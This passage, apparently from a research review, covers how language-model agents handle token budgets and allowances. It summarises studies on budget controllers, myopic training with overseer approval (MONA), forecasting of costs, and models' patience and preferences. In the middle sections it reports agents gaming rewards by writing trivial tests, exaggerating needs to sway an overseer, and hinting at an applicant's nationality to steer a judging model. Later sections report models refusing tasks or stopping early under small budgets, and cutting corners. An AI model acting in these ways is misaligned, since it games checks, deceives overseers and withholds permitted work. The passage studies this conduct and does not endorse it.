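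The newer *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small controller to make a similar choice for a language-model agent. Before each action, the controller decides whether the agent gets a short or a long reasoning allowance. In one set-up, the agent has 8,192 tokens for up to 20 rounds, and the allowances are 128 and 1,024 tokens. If every allowance counts in full against the budget and the agent needs all 20 rounds, at most six of the allowances can be long. For training, Yan and colleagues restored the same situation twice, granted a short allowance once and a long one once, and ran both to the end of the task. The controller learned to predict the difference in outcome and to subtract two penalties for pressure on the remaining budget.

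In one test of agents with a searchable memory, the controller reached 81.3% success, against 74.8% when the agent always got the long allowance if the budget permitted and 71.0% when it always got the short one. In another memory test, always granting the long allowance reached 83.9%, against 81.3% for the controller. The charges behave much like a shadow price, but Yan and colleagues built this behavior into the formula, which keeps the prices positive and reduces the charges to zero at the last decision. The controller did the saving for the language model, which did not change during training.

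### Whether short episodes guarantee indifference

If the return stops at the end of an episode, a policy might seem certain to be indifferent to everything afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for incentives: an agent trained on the ordinary return can gain from controlling states and rewards only up to the final step, T, while an agent trained only on its immediate reward has no such incentive beyond the current step.

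They also tested the effect of the horizon on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each episode the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Easy tests brought no extra reward in the first step but made the second step easier. When training credited the first step with the reward from the second, the model learned to write trivial tests. When the rewards were the same but the first step got no credit for the second, the model did not learn to do this, although it had tried trivial tests during training. The experiment was about cheating, but saving is similar in that an early choice pays off only later.

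Still, an agent can plan ahead without having been rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs, and that a model may have a character, instilled in other ways, that leads it to pursue things reinforcement learning did not encourage. Even when short episodes remove one reason to save, a language model might conserve a balance because it has learned thrift from human writing.

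An older experiment shows how a training procedure can reward foresight by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if it favours a behaviour that would improve performance but that the learner would not learn even with ample training. In the test, a very simple program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next, much like leaving a small need unmet to save a token. The discount factor was 0, meaning future rewards did not count, so the program should always have defected, and with ordinary training it did.

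Adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed the behaviour. Constant cooperators earn 0 per round and constant defectors lose 0.5, so cooperators were more likely to be copied. Large populations often learned to cooperate even though each learner's own objective did not count the next round. A different outer loop, which adjusted the program to maximise reward over several rounds, had the same effect.

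Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without selection. They trained a program with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, using a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A program that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with the reward from that earlier choice. The estimated value of the current action therefore includes a benefit that the previous one produced.

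These were toy programs, so the result does not show how often the same thing happens with language models. But developers do select among versions of their agents. If they train on single tasks and then keep the versions that do best over a month with a fixed allowance, they may select for saving that the training never reinforced. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's restraint benefited another. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most of the simple tests but did not work in a simulated news recommender. A balance shared by several agents could weaken selection for saving in the same way, because one agent may spend what another saves.

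### Approval in place of long-run reward

*MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval score, which replaces long-run reward. The overseer scores each action by how useful it is likely to be later, before seeing its consequences. This is meant to stop the agent from learning harmful multi-step strategies that the overseer does not understand, while still letting it learn plans that the overseer considers sensible.

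For an allowance, the overseer could score each request by how well it uses the remaining balance. Like paying for unspent tokens, this could work even in one-round episodes, but the agent's policy would depend on the overseer's estimate of what a token will buy. If the overseer thought a saved token was worth only 0.5, the agent would learn to spend it on a need of 1.

Approval can also encourage dishonest requests. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement, and that their method does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. An agent that needs 1 unit but claims to need 10 can make a wasteful request look prudent. If the overseer relies on the agent's description, training will reinforce the exaggeration that the allowance was supposed to discourage.

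The overseer could check how the rest of the budget period turned out instead of relying on descriptions. That would make the reward depend on long-run consequences again and bring back the strategies that *MONA* aims to exclude. In a test with loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to hint at an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the hint affected the decision. A developer who trains agents to be short-sighted for safety therefore gives up much of the incentive effect that an allowance depends on. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, partly because it may reduce performance.

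### Selection without foresight

A budget can also shape behaviour by determining which agents remain. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a population of agents that compete to work on a task. Each agent consists of two prompts for the same unchanging language model, one to decide when to act and one to produce the action. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a store of wealth. The prompts respond to the task but not to the agent's wealth, so a low balance doesn't change how an agent behaves.

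The economy works as follows:

1. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents that want to act performs an action. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task.
2. All agents pay a periodic rent, so inactive ones also lose wealth.
3. An agent whose wealth falls below zero leaves the population.
4. New agents enter with altered versions of a rich agent's prompts or corrected versions of a failed agent's. A newcomer bids slightly more than its strongest rival, so that it wins at least once, and its bid never changes afterwards.

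Suppose an action is worth 10 on average, counting both the reward and the payment from the next agent. An agent that bids 12 loses 2 each time it wins, so if it starts with 5 credits, it goes bankrupt after three wins. An agent that bids 6 gains 4 each time and is likely to become a parent. Its offspring bid slightly more and take over its wins. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up just below the value of the best available agent, if the situation keeps recurring, payoffs are stable and good new agents keep appearing.

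On a set of financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5% accuracy, compared with 45% for a single agent with all the tools. Accuracy fell to 48% without the auction, to 33.5% without copies of successful agents and to 26% without corrected versions of failed ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from copying and correcting agents. A language model rewrites the prompts of failed agents, so the corrections involve more than blind selection. Qi and colleagues tried letting the model choose bids or making bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They turned off all payments for the final tests, so budgets could affect those results only through the earlier training.

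Selection of this kind does not make an agent reveal its current need. A fixed bid reflects the average value of acting on the occasions when the agent wins. If that value is 10 a fifth of the time and 1 otherwise, the agent bids the same amount on both kinds of occasion, and the bid can settle no higher than about 2.8. The population could do better by producing a specialist that acts only when the value is 10, provided that agents can recognize those occasions from the situation. Finding such a specialist takes many failures. These do little harm in training, but a user whose only agent went bankrupt would have to go without the resource.

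## Whether language-model agents react to a budget they are shown

Outsiders can rarely inspect how a commercial language model was trained, but they can show an agent its balance and see whether its choices change. Most such tests set a budget for a single task. The budget usually limits text tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, rather than the one-use request tokens in the earlier examples. Leftover tokens have no use after the task, so the agent has a reason to economise only if it might run out before it finishes or if its score falls as it uses more.

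### A meter that changed nothing

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) reports the clearest negative result. The work is not peer-reviewed, and Ramp sells spending controls to companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding that agents cannot control their own spending. Ramp's researchers had GPT-5.4 solve tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. The agent worked only through a command line and had 50,000 tokens for each task.

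The prompt included a live count of the tokens the agent had used and had left, and a warning that the run would stop and the task would fail if the budget ran out. Agents built on several model families never mentioned the budget in over 14,000 messages. Their success rates, average token use and number of turns did not change noticeably either.

Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, which again made no visible difference. Next, Ramp gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, but the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

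Finally, the researchers made the agent choose whether to continue or stop when it reached the limit. It continued 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% when the prompt presented both options neutrally. The choice therefore depended partly on wording unrelated to the state of the work. Ramp does not say how many decisions these percentages cover. It also gives no figures for the comparisons that showed no change, so small savings may have gone unnoticed.

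An agent could respond to a budget without mentioning it, so the unchanged spending is better evidence than the silence. There are at least three possible explanations, and each suggests a different remedy:

- The agent does not track its balance. A clearer or more frequent display should then help.
- It cannot forecast what the remaining work will cost or whether the work will succeed. Someone else's forecast should then help.
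- It sees no reason to economise. It would then need a different reward or different training.

Ramp favours the explanation that the agents have no reason to economise, suggesting that training never rewarded these models for frugality. It adds that an agent told to finish a task would be sabotaging itself by stopping. Choosing to continue 79% of the time may therefore be sensible, whatever the agent knows about its balance.

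### Tracking the balance

If poor tracking were the main problem, reminders should improve results. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* by comparing the budget message with a placebo, a neutral sentence of about the same length. Their agent, which ran on an open model with 30 billion parameters, repaired short Python functions and received the number of hidden tests passed after each attempt. The main cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Each row below covers 544 runs on the same 136 tasks.

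| Cap and message | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No 1,532-token cap, no message | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No 1,532-token cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap, no message | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The budget message raised the agent's success rate by 4.4 percentage points over no message, but a neutral placebo sentence raised it by 7.2 points. The budget message therefore did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. A countdown at every turn did no better than a neutral line in the same place (58.0% against 58.7%). Telling the agent to plan within the budget, or warning it that exceeding the budget would end the attempt, did not help either.

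The runs without the cap are a better test of whether the agent limits its own token use. When the prompt gave a total budget of 1,532 tokens, 121 of the 544 runs still continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000. When the prompt gave no budget, 136 did. The agent had no running count in these runs, so it may not have known how many tokens it had used, but a count made no difference to success under the cap.

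Nabi and colleagues tested only one neutral wording. It described the task as part of an automated evaluation, which may itself have changed the agent's behaviour. The tasks also left little room for pacing, since an agent with enough budget for only two attempts has few ways to spread it out. A larger model on a longer task might behave differently.

Some agents react to the size of a budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents questions to answer and a budget for their actions. Searching local files used 18 units of the budget, reading a document 22, a wider web search 70 and a "deep research" tool 260. An agent could continue after exceeding its budget, but the attempt counted as a failure.

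On 115 questions, the agent could find the necessary evidence only through deep research, which would take about 322 units in total. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. It used deep research on none of these questions with the smallest budget, one with the middle budget and three with the largest. In 64–79% of attempts, it used no tools.

Another 72 questions needed only a search that used few units, not deep research. The agents had budgets of 90, 240 or 480 units for these questions. As the budget rose, average spending went from 34 to 62 to 90 units for GPT-5.4, from 122 to 161 to 191 for a Claude Sonnet model, and from 116 to 191 to 248 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra spending did not improve the agents' choice of action. Gemini used deep research on 19.4% of the questions with the largest budget, compared with 1.4% with the smaller two.

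The budget therefore affected how all three models behaved. They may have put more effort into a question when the budget was large, without comparing the price of each action with what remained. An agent that planned its spending would have spent the same on the easy questions under all three budgets. Wu and colleagues ran each question only once at each budget, so the small differences in GPT-5.4's use of deep research could be chance, but spending rose with the budget in all three models.

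Poor budget tracking causes some failures on longer jobs. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into efficient programs that could handle a large workload. Many runs used up the budget before the agent had finished. When allowed to continue past the limit, some agents did much better, but most still fell short for other reasons. One agent saw lines 1–49 of a file and concluded that there were only 49 items to process, when there were millions. It submitted 49 answers with almost 4.95 million tokens unused.

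### Forecasting the cost

Knowing its remaining budget is of little use to an agent that does not know how much work remains. Token use is especially hard to predict because a typical agent rereads the whole history of a task at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. A task that takes twice as many steps as expected can therefore use almost four times as many tokens.

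Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, reports on a study of coding agents by researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and elsewhere. The cost of running the same agent on the same task varied by a factor of up to 30, and the models consistently underestimated how many tokens they would use. If costs vary that much between identical runs, even a good forecaster can predict only a wide range.

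*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models for such ranges. The models first completed tasks without a budget. The researchers then replayed each run one turn at a time and asked the same model how much more it would spend, or whether the task had become impossible. Because the original runs had no budget, this measures forecasting separately from any willingness to save.

The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and managing a warehouse. In every combination of model and task, the forecasts were more often too low than too high. On software repairs that succeeded, the true remaining cost fell within the predicted range between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most repairs (71.9%), but its ranges were right only 30.3% of the time, while GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8% and had the most accurate ranges.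 Success at tasks correlated only weakly with awareness of their cost (about 0.35). Lin, Wang and colleagues say in one place that this figure refers to the accuracy of the ranges and in another that it refers to predictions of success, so it is only a rough indication.

The models also flagged failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still labelled the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had gone. Stopping each run when the model first labelled the task impossible would still have cut token use on failed runs by 28–64%, but it would have lowered overall success by 1.6–4.2 percentage points.

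Training improved the forecasts, though unevenly. A model with 7 billion parameters learned from examples to predict whether it would solve a puzzle, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges for the number of tokens it still needed improved less, containing the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further reinforcement learning. In the warehouse task, where the model forecast money instead of tokens, its ranges contained the true value 78.5% of the time after training. But models trained on one task kept only 17–36% of their trained score when they moved to another. An agent may therefore need to practice forecasting on the kind of work its allowance will cover.

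*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes a newer training scheme in which the prompt tells the agent to state before each step how many tokens the step will use, and to keep to that number. After the step, the agent is told how many tokens it used and how much of the budget remains.

### A controller with a reason to stop

Ramp's follow-up experiment tested forecasting under a scoring rule that did give agents a reason to refuse more spending. When the coding agent reached its limit, a separate controller model received the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands entered, but not the coding agent's assessment of its own work. The controller scored 1 point for approving more spending if the task later succeeded, 0 for approving if it failed, and half a point for refusing in either case. It should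 therefore have approved only when the chance of success was above 50%.

The researchers used 100 tasks that had reached the limit, half of which would succeed with more budget, so always approving or always refusing would be correct 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions with each kind of information. "Colleague" means a short recommendation in the prompt.

| Controller | Work so far only | Told "about half" succeed | Told this task's probability | Wrong advice from colleague | Right advice from colleague |
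|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56 | 52 | 100 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 56 | 100 | 20 | 84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 60 | 100 | 18 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 62 | 100 | 52 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 61 | 100 | 34 | 90 |

With 100 tasks, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 scored higher when they saw just the work. Every controller scored perfectly when given the task's chance of success, so the difficulty lay in estimating it. But comparing a given number with one half is easy, and an operator would not normally have that number.

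Ramp writes that four of the six controllers approved "in almost every case" when they saw only the work. This contradicts its own accuracy figures, which imply that every controller approved between 53% and 59% of requests. The controllers seem to have been mainly poor at telling tasks apart, and only slightly biased towards approval.

Advice influenced the agents far more than the evidence in the work did. A wrong recommendation pushed five of the six agents below chance, and warning them that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. Ramp concludes that control over spending belongs outside the agent. Commercial platforms already offer this. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced cap that pauses a session on Anthropic's platform.

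### Seeing a reason to save

In *ALLOCBENCH*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave models the same budgeting problem in different forms. Neither a missing budget display nor a general inability to budget can explain their results. In the problem, an agent sees 60 items of eight types, one at a time, and may choose at most three types to keep. Keeping a type earns a point for the current item and for every later item of that type. Three types make up about 85% of the items, but the agent has to discover which ones. The problem resembles the earlier example of saving a token for a high need.

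In the simplest form, the items are coloured balls. In another, they are maths problems, and the agent claims a type by calling a tool. A third form also requires the agent to write a program for each type it claims, but the agent's score does not depend on whether the program works. In the full form, the agent has to build a working program that it can reuse. The table shows how often a model chose a type it was seeing for the first time.

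| Model | Coloured balls | Maths problems | Program required but not scored | Working program required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

When collecting coloured balls, all four models usually waited for a type to recur before committing to it. When they had to build tools, they almost always committed to a type the first time they saw it, even though the order of items and the budget were the same. In the transcripts, Opus 4.8 discussed recurrence and saving its choices when it was collecting balls, but when writing programs it did not mention the budget until it was nearly exhausted.

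Choosing early is not a clear mistake given what the agent knows. Wang and Xu calculate that if the agent assumes nothing about which types are common, waiting for a second appearance earns 37.0 points on average and choosing at first sight earns 36.7. In the sequences they used, which always include a rare type near the start, waiting earns 43.0 points and choosing at first sight earns 34.6. More importantly, the same model used opposite policies for the same problem.

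A further test gave Haiku 4.5 a budget of three choices and raised the points deducted for each choice from 0 to 24, more than even a common type would normally earn back. With coloured balls, Haiku's rate of choosing a type at first sight fell from 22.7% to 5.7%. When it had to write programs, the rate was 97.3% without the deduction and 98.6% with it.

The price therefore made Haiku wait longer with the balls, but it did not stop Haiku from buying. At the highest charge, Haiku ended an average of 33.4 points down. The right response was to choose nothing, which would have left it at zero.

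Wang and Xu suspect the cause is training on unrelated coding problems, each rewarded separately. They did not test this explanation, which applies the earlier argument about short episodes to tools. In a related experiment, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to wait in the ball game. Its rate of choosing at first sight fell from 74% to 6%, and the improvement carried over to similar games about coins or arrows. But when the items were maths problems, the trained model was no more likely to wait than the original. An allowance tested in a simple game could therefore fail in the work the operator intended it for.

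### Where a visible budget did help

Search agents provide the clearest contrary result. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed agents how many searches and page visits they had used and how many remained. They tested three models on three sets of difficult questions, with a limit of 100 uses per tool. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

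When the limit stayed the same, agents spent more with the display. In a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10 uses per tool, the display raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% and the average cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. Liu and colleagues also report a 31% saving, but that compares an agent with the display and 10 uses per tool to one with no display and 100 uses per tool. Without the display, the agent made about 14 searches per question even when it could make 100, often stopping because it judged its answer good enough or was stuck. The display seems to have helped mainly by encouraging agents to use more of the budget they already had.

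These agents also received advice on how to use their tools at different budget levels, and no group received a neutral message. Given Nabi and colleagues' placebo result, gains of this size are weak evidence that the balance itself caused them. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because a search agent can count its remaining searches exactly, while a coding agent has to guess how many tokens its next step will take.

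There is also evidence that agents can react too strongly to limits. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its progress and finish tasks more decisively as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Fortune (2025) reports that Cognition also saw it cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even if plenty remained.

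Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer's guide to a feature for Claude Opus 4.7 and several later models, describes a running countdown of tokens that is shown to the model. Anthropic says the model uses the countdown to pace its work and finish gracefully. The budget is advisory, so the model can exceed it. Anthropic, which sells the models, gives no measurements to support its claim.

The guide also warns that Claude may refuse a task, do much less of it or stop early if the budget is clearly too small. Claude can also stop early if a developer's software resends the whole conversation at each step and subtracts those repeated tokens from the balance, because the countdown then shows less budget than is actually left.

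Tests on models released since mid-2026 are scarcer. Anthropic's guide lists Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 among its supported models but reports no test of either. GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model in the experiments above, and it was the only one in Wang and Xu's test that remained fairly selective when it had to write code. They ran it with extended reasoning switched off because the interface they used did not allow reasoning and tools together. They think turning reasoning on probably wouldn't remove the failure with working programs, but they did not test this.

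## Whether language models value what they will be allowed later

Unlike the single-task budgets in most of those tests, an unspent allowance remains available after the task ends, but a different agent may spend it. A language-model agent typically runs for one task and stops, and the next run may have the same model and user but no memory of the first. Being able to use the allowance later can influence the first agent only if it gives some weight to what happens after its run ends.

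### Who gets the saved balance

A saved token might go to a later step of the same run, a later run that can read the first one's notes, another copy of the model working on something else, or the user's next task. If an agent cared only about its own future, someone would have to decide which of these runs counts as its own. But an agent can save without self-interest, as a caretaker who retires in June can leave heating oil for a successor. Its goal needs to cover the period when someone will use the token.

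Let w be how much the round in which the token will be used counts toward the agent's goal, relative to the current round. In the example of one token and two rounds, where a saved token is worth 2.8 on average, w has the same threshold as the discount factor, about 0.36. But w can be 0 or 1 for reasons unrelated to patience. It is 1 if the user asks the agent to keep the laboratory's jobs running all month, whoever spends the token, and 0 if the user asks it to finish tonight's job and the second round comes after that.

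The table shows what an agent that plans well should do with its token when its current need is 1.

| Who would use the saved token | Goal: finish tonight's job | Goal: keep this user's work going all month |
|---|---|---|
| The same run, later in tonight's job | Save | Save |
| Another run for the same user, next week | Spend | Save |
| A copy working on the same user's other project | Spend | Save |
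| Another user's agent, from a shared balance | Spend | Spend |

Sharing a balance can remove the incentive to save even when the goal is long enough. Suppose several users' agents draw on one balance and each is equally likely to take the saved token. With two users, the token is worth 1.4 to the agent that saves it, which is still more than 1. With three, it is worth only 0.93, so the agent should spend it.

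A later run can use saved tokens without remembering who saved them or why, so memory matters less than it might seem. But if an earlier run saved the tokens for a deadline and left no note, the later run may mistake them for spare budget.

If the user's goal ends before leftover tokens could be used, spending everything best serves that goal, however patient the agent is. Many instructions are unclear about whether the goal extends to later work, such as whether an agent told to "fix this bug" should also consider next week's bugs. An operator could test how an agent reads such instructions by changing one sentence about who may use the leftover tokens while keeping the agent's need and balance fixed. If the agent saves for its user's next task but not for a stranger's, it is responding to who is entitled to the tokens. If it saves in both cases, it may only be saving out of habit.

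### Patience in questionnaires

An agent whose goal covers later rounds might still give them less weight because they are later. Researchers have mostly measured this with hypothetical choices between sooner and later rewards. If a model prefers 100 dollars today to 110 dollars in a month, but not to 120 dollars, then it gives a dollar in a month between 0.83 and 0.91 times the weight of a dollar today.

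*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) includes a patience test of this general kind, made up of independent questions. Alongside each model's patience score, it reports a reliability score, which measures whether the choices are coherent, and a competency score, which measures how well the model does in the same or a very similar setting when it has a single clear objective. Competency matters because the choices of a model that cannot do the task at all reveal little about its preferences. The models came out between May 2024 and November 2025, and most of the recent ones scored well on both checks. Rewording the test in 36 ways changed the patience scores little.

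Stable answers do not show that a model would save an allowance. Fish and colleagues checked whether scores carry over to other settings, but they used a different test, on efficiency and equality, and compared its scores with measures of political bias.

Questionnaires also cover much longer delays than an allowance does. Suppose a model gives a month's delay a weight of 0.83, the impatient end of the range above, and an allowance covers 100 rounds in a month. With steady discounting, the weight per round is the hundredth root of 0.83, or about 0.998, far above the 0.36 that the token example requires. A model with a weight below 0.36 per round would prefer 1 dollar now to 20,000 dollars ten rounds later, about three days from now, which is far more extreme than ordinary impatience. An agent that gives ordinary answers about money but still spends its tokens at once is therefore probably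 failing to plan, or pursuing a goal that ends too early.

Discounting need not be steady, though. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported signs of hyperbolic discounting in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A hyperbolic discounter gives a benefit t rounds away the weight

1 / (1 + k · t),

where k sets how steeply the weight falls at first. Such an agent can change its mind as a round approaches. Take k = 2, with time counted in rounds, and ask the agent what it will do with a need of 1 ten rounds from now. Seen from that distance, spending in round 10 has a weight of 1/21 and saving until round 11 a weight of 1/23, so a saved token is worth about 2.6 times as much as a spent one. The agent plans to save. When round 10 arrives, saving has a weight of 1/3, the token is worth 0.93, and the agent spends it on the need of 1. An operator who asked for a spending plan in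 advance would see a thrifty one, and the agent would then break it.

GPT-4o's answers about money do not imply a curve nearly as steep as this from one round to the next. But the example shows why asking about a distant choice is a poor substitute for observing the choice itself.

### Short-sightedness in play

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) instead infers foresight from how models play games. Each game lasts one to five rounds, and the language model plays against a scripted partner whose rule appears in the prompt. In every round, both players receive 10 new tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10.

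- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes increases the two players' combined earnings but costs the contributor more than it returns.
- In the collective-risk game, both may lose part of their tokens if they contribute too little together.
- In the common-pool game, both extract from a shared stock that can run down or collapse.

Choices in the games also affect an environmental score, which is never paid out as money. Abels and colleagues assume that the model values an outcome as

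U = [m · ((1 − a) · X + a · Y) − q · |X − Y| + e · E] / 10.

X is the model's own earnings, Y the partner's and E the environmental score. The weights m, q and e apply to earnings, inequality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The altruism share a, between 0 and 1, divides the weight on earnings between the two players.

The value of an action is the expected change in U plus δ times the value of the best continuation. A one-step planner looks only at the change in U. Abels and colleagues allow a model to switch between the two ways of choosing, so that it picks a given action with probability

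(1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p(full) + ω · p(one-step)] + ε / 11.

Here ω is the probability of planning only one step ahead, and ε is the probability of picking one of the 11 actions at random. Under both p(full) and p(one-step), actions with higher values are more probable. One parameter sets how strongly an action's value affects its probability, and another allows for a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action.

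The formula separates two kinds of short-sightedness that would affect an allowance differently. In the token example, an agent with δ = 0.3 and ω = 0 always spends on a need of 1, so only 20% of its first-round requests reflect a need of 10. An agent with δ = 1 and ω = 0.3 spends on a need of 1 only 30% of the time, so about 45% of its first-round requests reflect a need of 10. Both calculations ignore random errors. The second agent would appear perfectly patient on a questionnaire that measured only δ.

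The common-pool game comes closest to an allowance, because extracting less now can leave more to earn from later. One setting that Abels and colleagues allow has two rounds, a full stock of 25 units that does not regrow, and a partner that extracts nothing. Each unit of effort costs one token. With the smallest values for crowding and break-even effort, the model's first-round choice has the following consequences.

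| Effort in round one | Gain in round one | Best possible gain in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.20 | 1.79 | 4.99 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 1.44 | 4.94 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 1.12 | 4.72 |

A player that cares only about its own earnings should choose 6 if δ is below about 0.31, 5 if δ is between about 0.31 and 0.85, and 4 if δ is higher. Its choice therefore shows roughly how much the player values the second round.

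A player that chose 4 might also have done so to protect the environment, since lower extraction leaves more of the stock. Choices in the other games also have more than one possible explanation. For example, Abels and colleagues note that a low contribution could come from a low weight on the partner's earnings, from discounting or from limited planning. To separate these explanations, they vary the rules over 500 scenarios per game and estimate all the parameters together, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a unique answer.

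They report the fitted preference weights but not the fitted values of δ and ω, so the study does not establish how short-sighted the models were. Their prior assumptions favour foresight, with means of 0.8 for δ and 0.2 for ω. They found that the full formula predicted unseen choices better than a version that assumed complete planning and almost no errors. But that version leaves out discounting, one-step planning, repetition and random choice all at once, so the improvement could come mostly from allowing for errors.

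### Stated preferences and choices in games

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 established or newly designed tests of social and environmental preferences. A model might divide tokens between itself and a passive recipient, or give up tokens to support an environmental cause. Whose benefit a model counts matters when an allowance is shared, and the tests show how far its answers on this can differ from its choices. None of the tests involved later rounds, so they do not show whether a model's stated patience predicts how patiently it plays.

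The three models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. When they weren't told what to value, their test answers gave about equal weight to their own earnings and the other person's. But the inferred altruism share was close to zero in all three games. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games than in the tests.

Poor planning cannot fully explain the gap. Abels and colleagues used the preferences measured in the tests to predict choices in the final round, when nothing remained to plan for, and the models still earned more for themselves than predicted. The results do not prove that the models are selfish in general, because each game was worded only one way and the partner was a script. But if a model treats another user's agent as it treated this partner, it would have little reason to leave tokens in a shared balance, even if it had just recommended an equal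 split in a questionnaire.

Instructions considerably changed how much weight models gave to a partner's earnings. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 short character descriptions that gave different weights to the model's own earnings, the partner's earnings, equality and the environment. In the games, the average inferred altruism share was 0.05 for models whose descriptions gave no direct weight to the partner's earnings, and 0.93 for models whose descriptions gave direct weight only to the partner's earnings. A user may therefore be able to make an agent value later tasks, or other people's tasks, by including them in its goal.

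But the effect of an instruction depended on the game. Models told to care only about the environment had an average inferred environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the common-pool game. The instruction may have had less influence there, or the choices in that game may have been harder to interpret. Either way, an instruction to conserve an allowance would need testing in the kind of work the agent will do.

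Behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another better than the questionnaire answers did, especially for the weights on earnings and the environment. When Abels and colleagues applied all the parameters fitted in one game to a different game, their predictions of the model's choices were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed it followed its instructions perfectly. This supports testing agents in small allocation games before giving them an allowance, although Wang and Xu's ball game showed that restraint learned in a simple game may not carry over to real tasks.

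### Promised rewards and the quality of work

A saved credit is a promise of something the agent may obtain later. If a model ranks one outcome above another, we might expect a promise of the higher-ranked outcome to influence its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries or funding different policies. A ranking fitted to part of each model's choices predicted 94% of its remaining choices on average, so the preferences were consistent. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version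 the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language-model judges compared the two entries without seeing the promise.

The table gives the share of comparisons won by the version named in the first column, leaving out ties.

| Version | Compared with | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
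| Strong appeal to do well | Same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Prize funds a harmful cause | No prize or sponsor | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred prize made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The strong appeal improved the work in 25 of them, so the models had room to improve and the judges could recognise better work. With 8,400 comparisons between preferred and unpreferred prizes, a large average effect would have been hard to miss.

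The models may not have believed in the sponsor. But they wrote worse entries when the prize would fund a harmful cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, so the promised outcome sometimes mattered. However, Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the models may have reacted to the words describing the cause without giving the outcome any weight.

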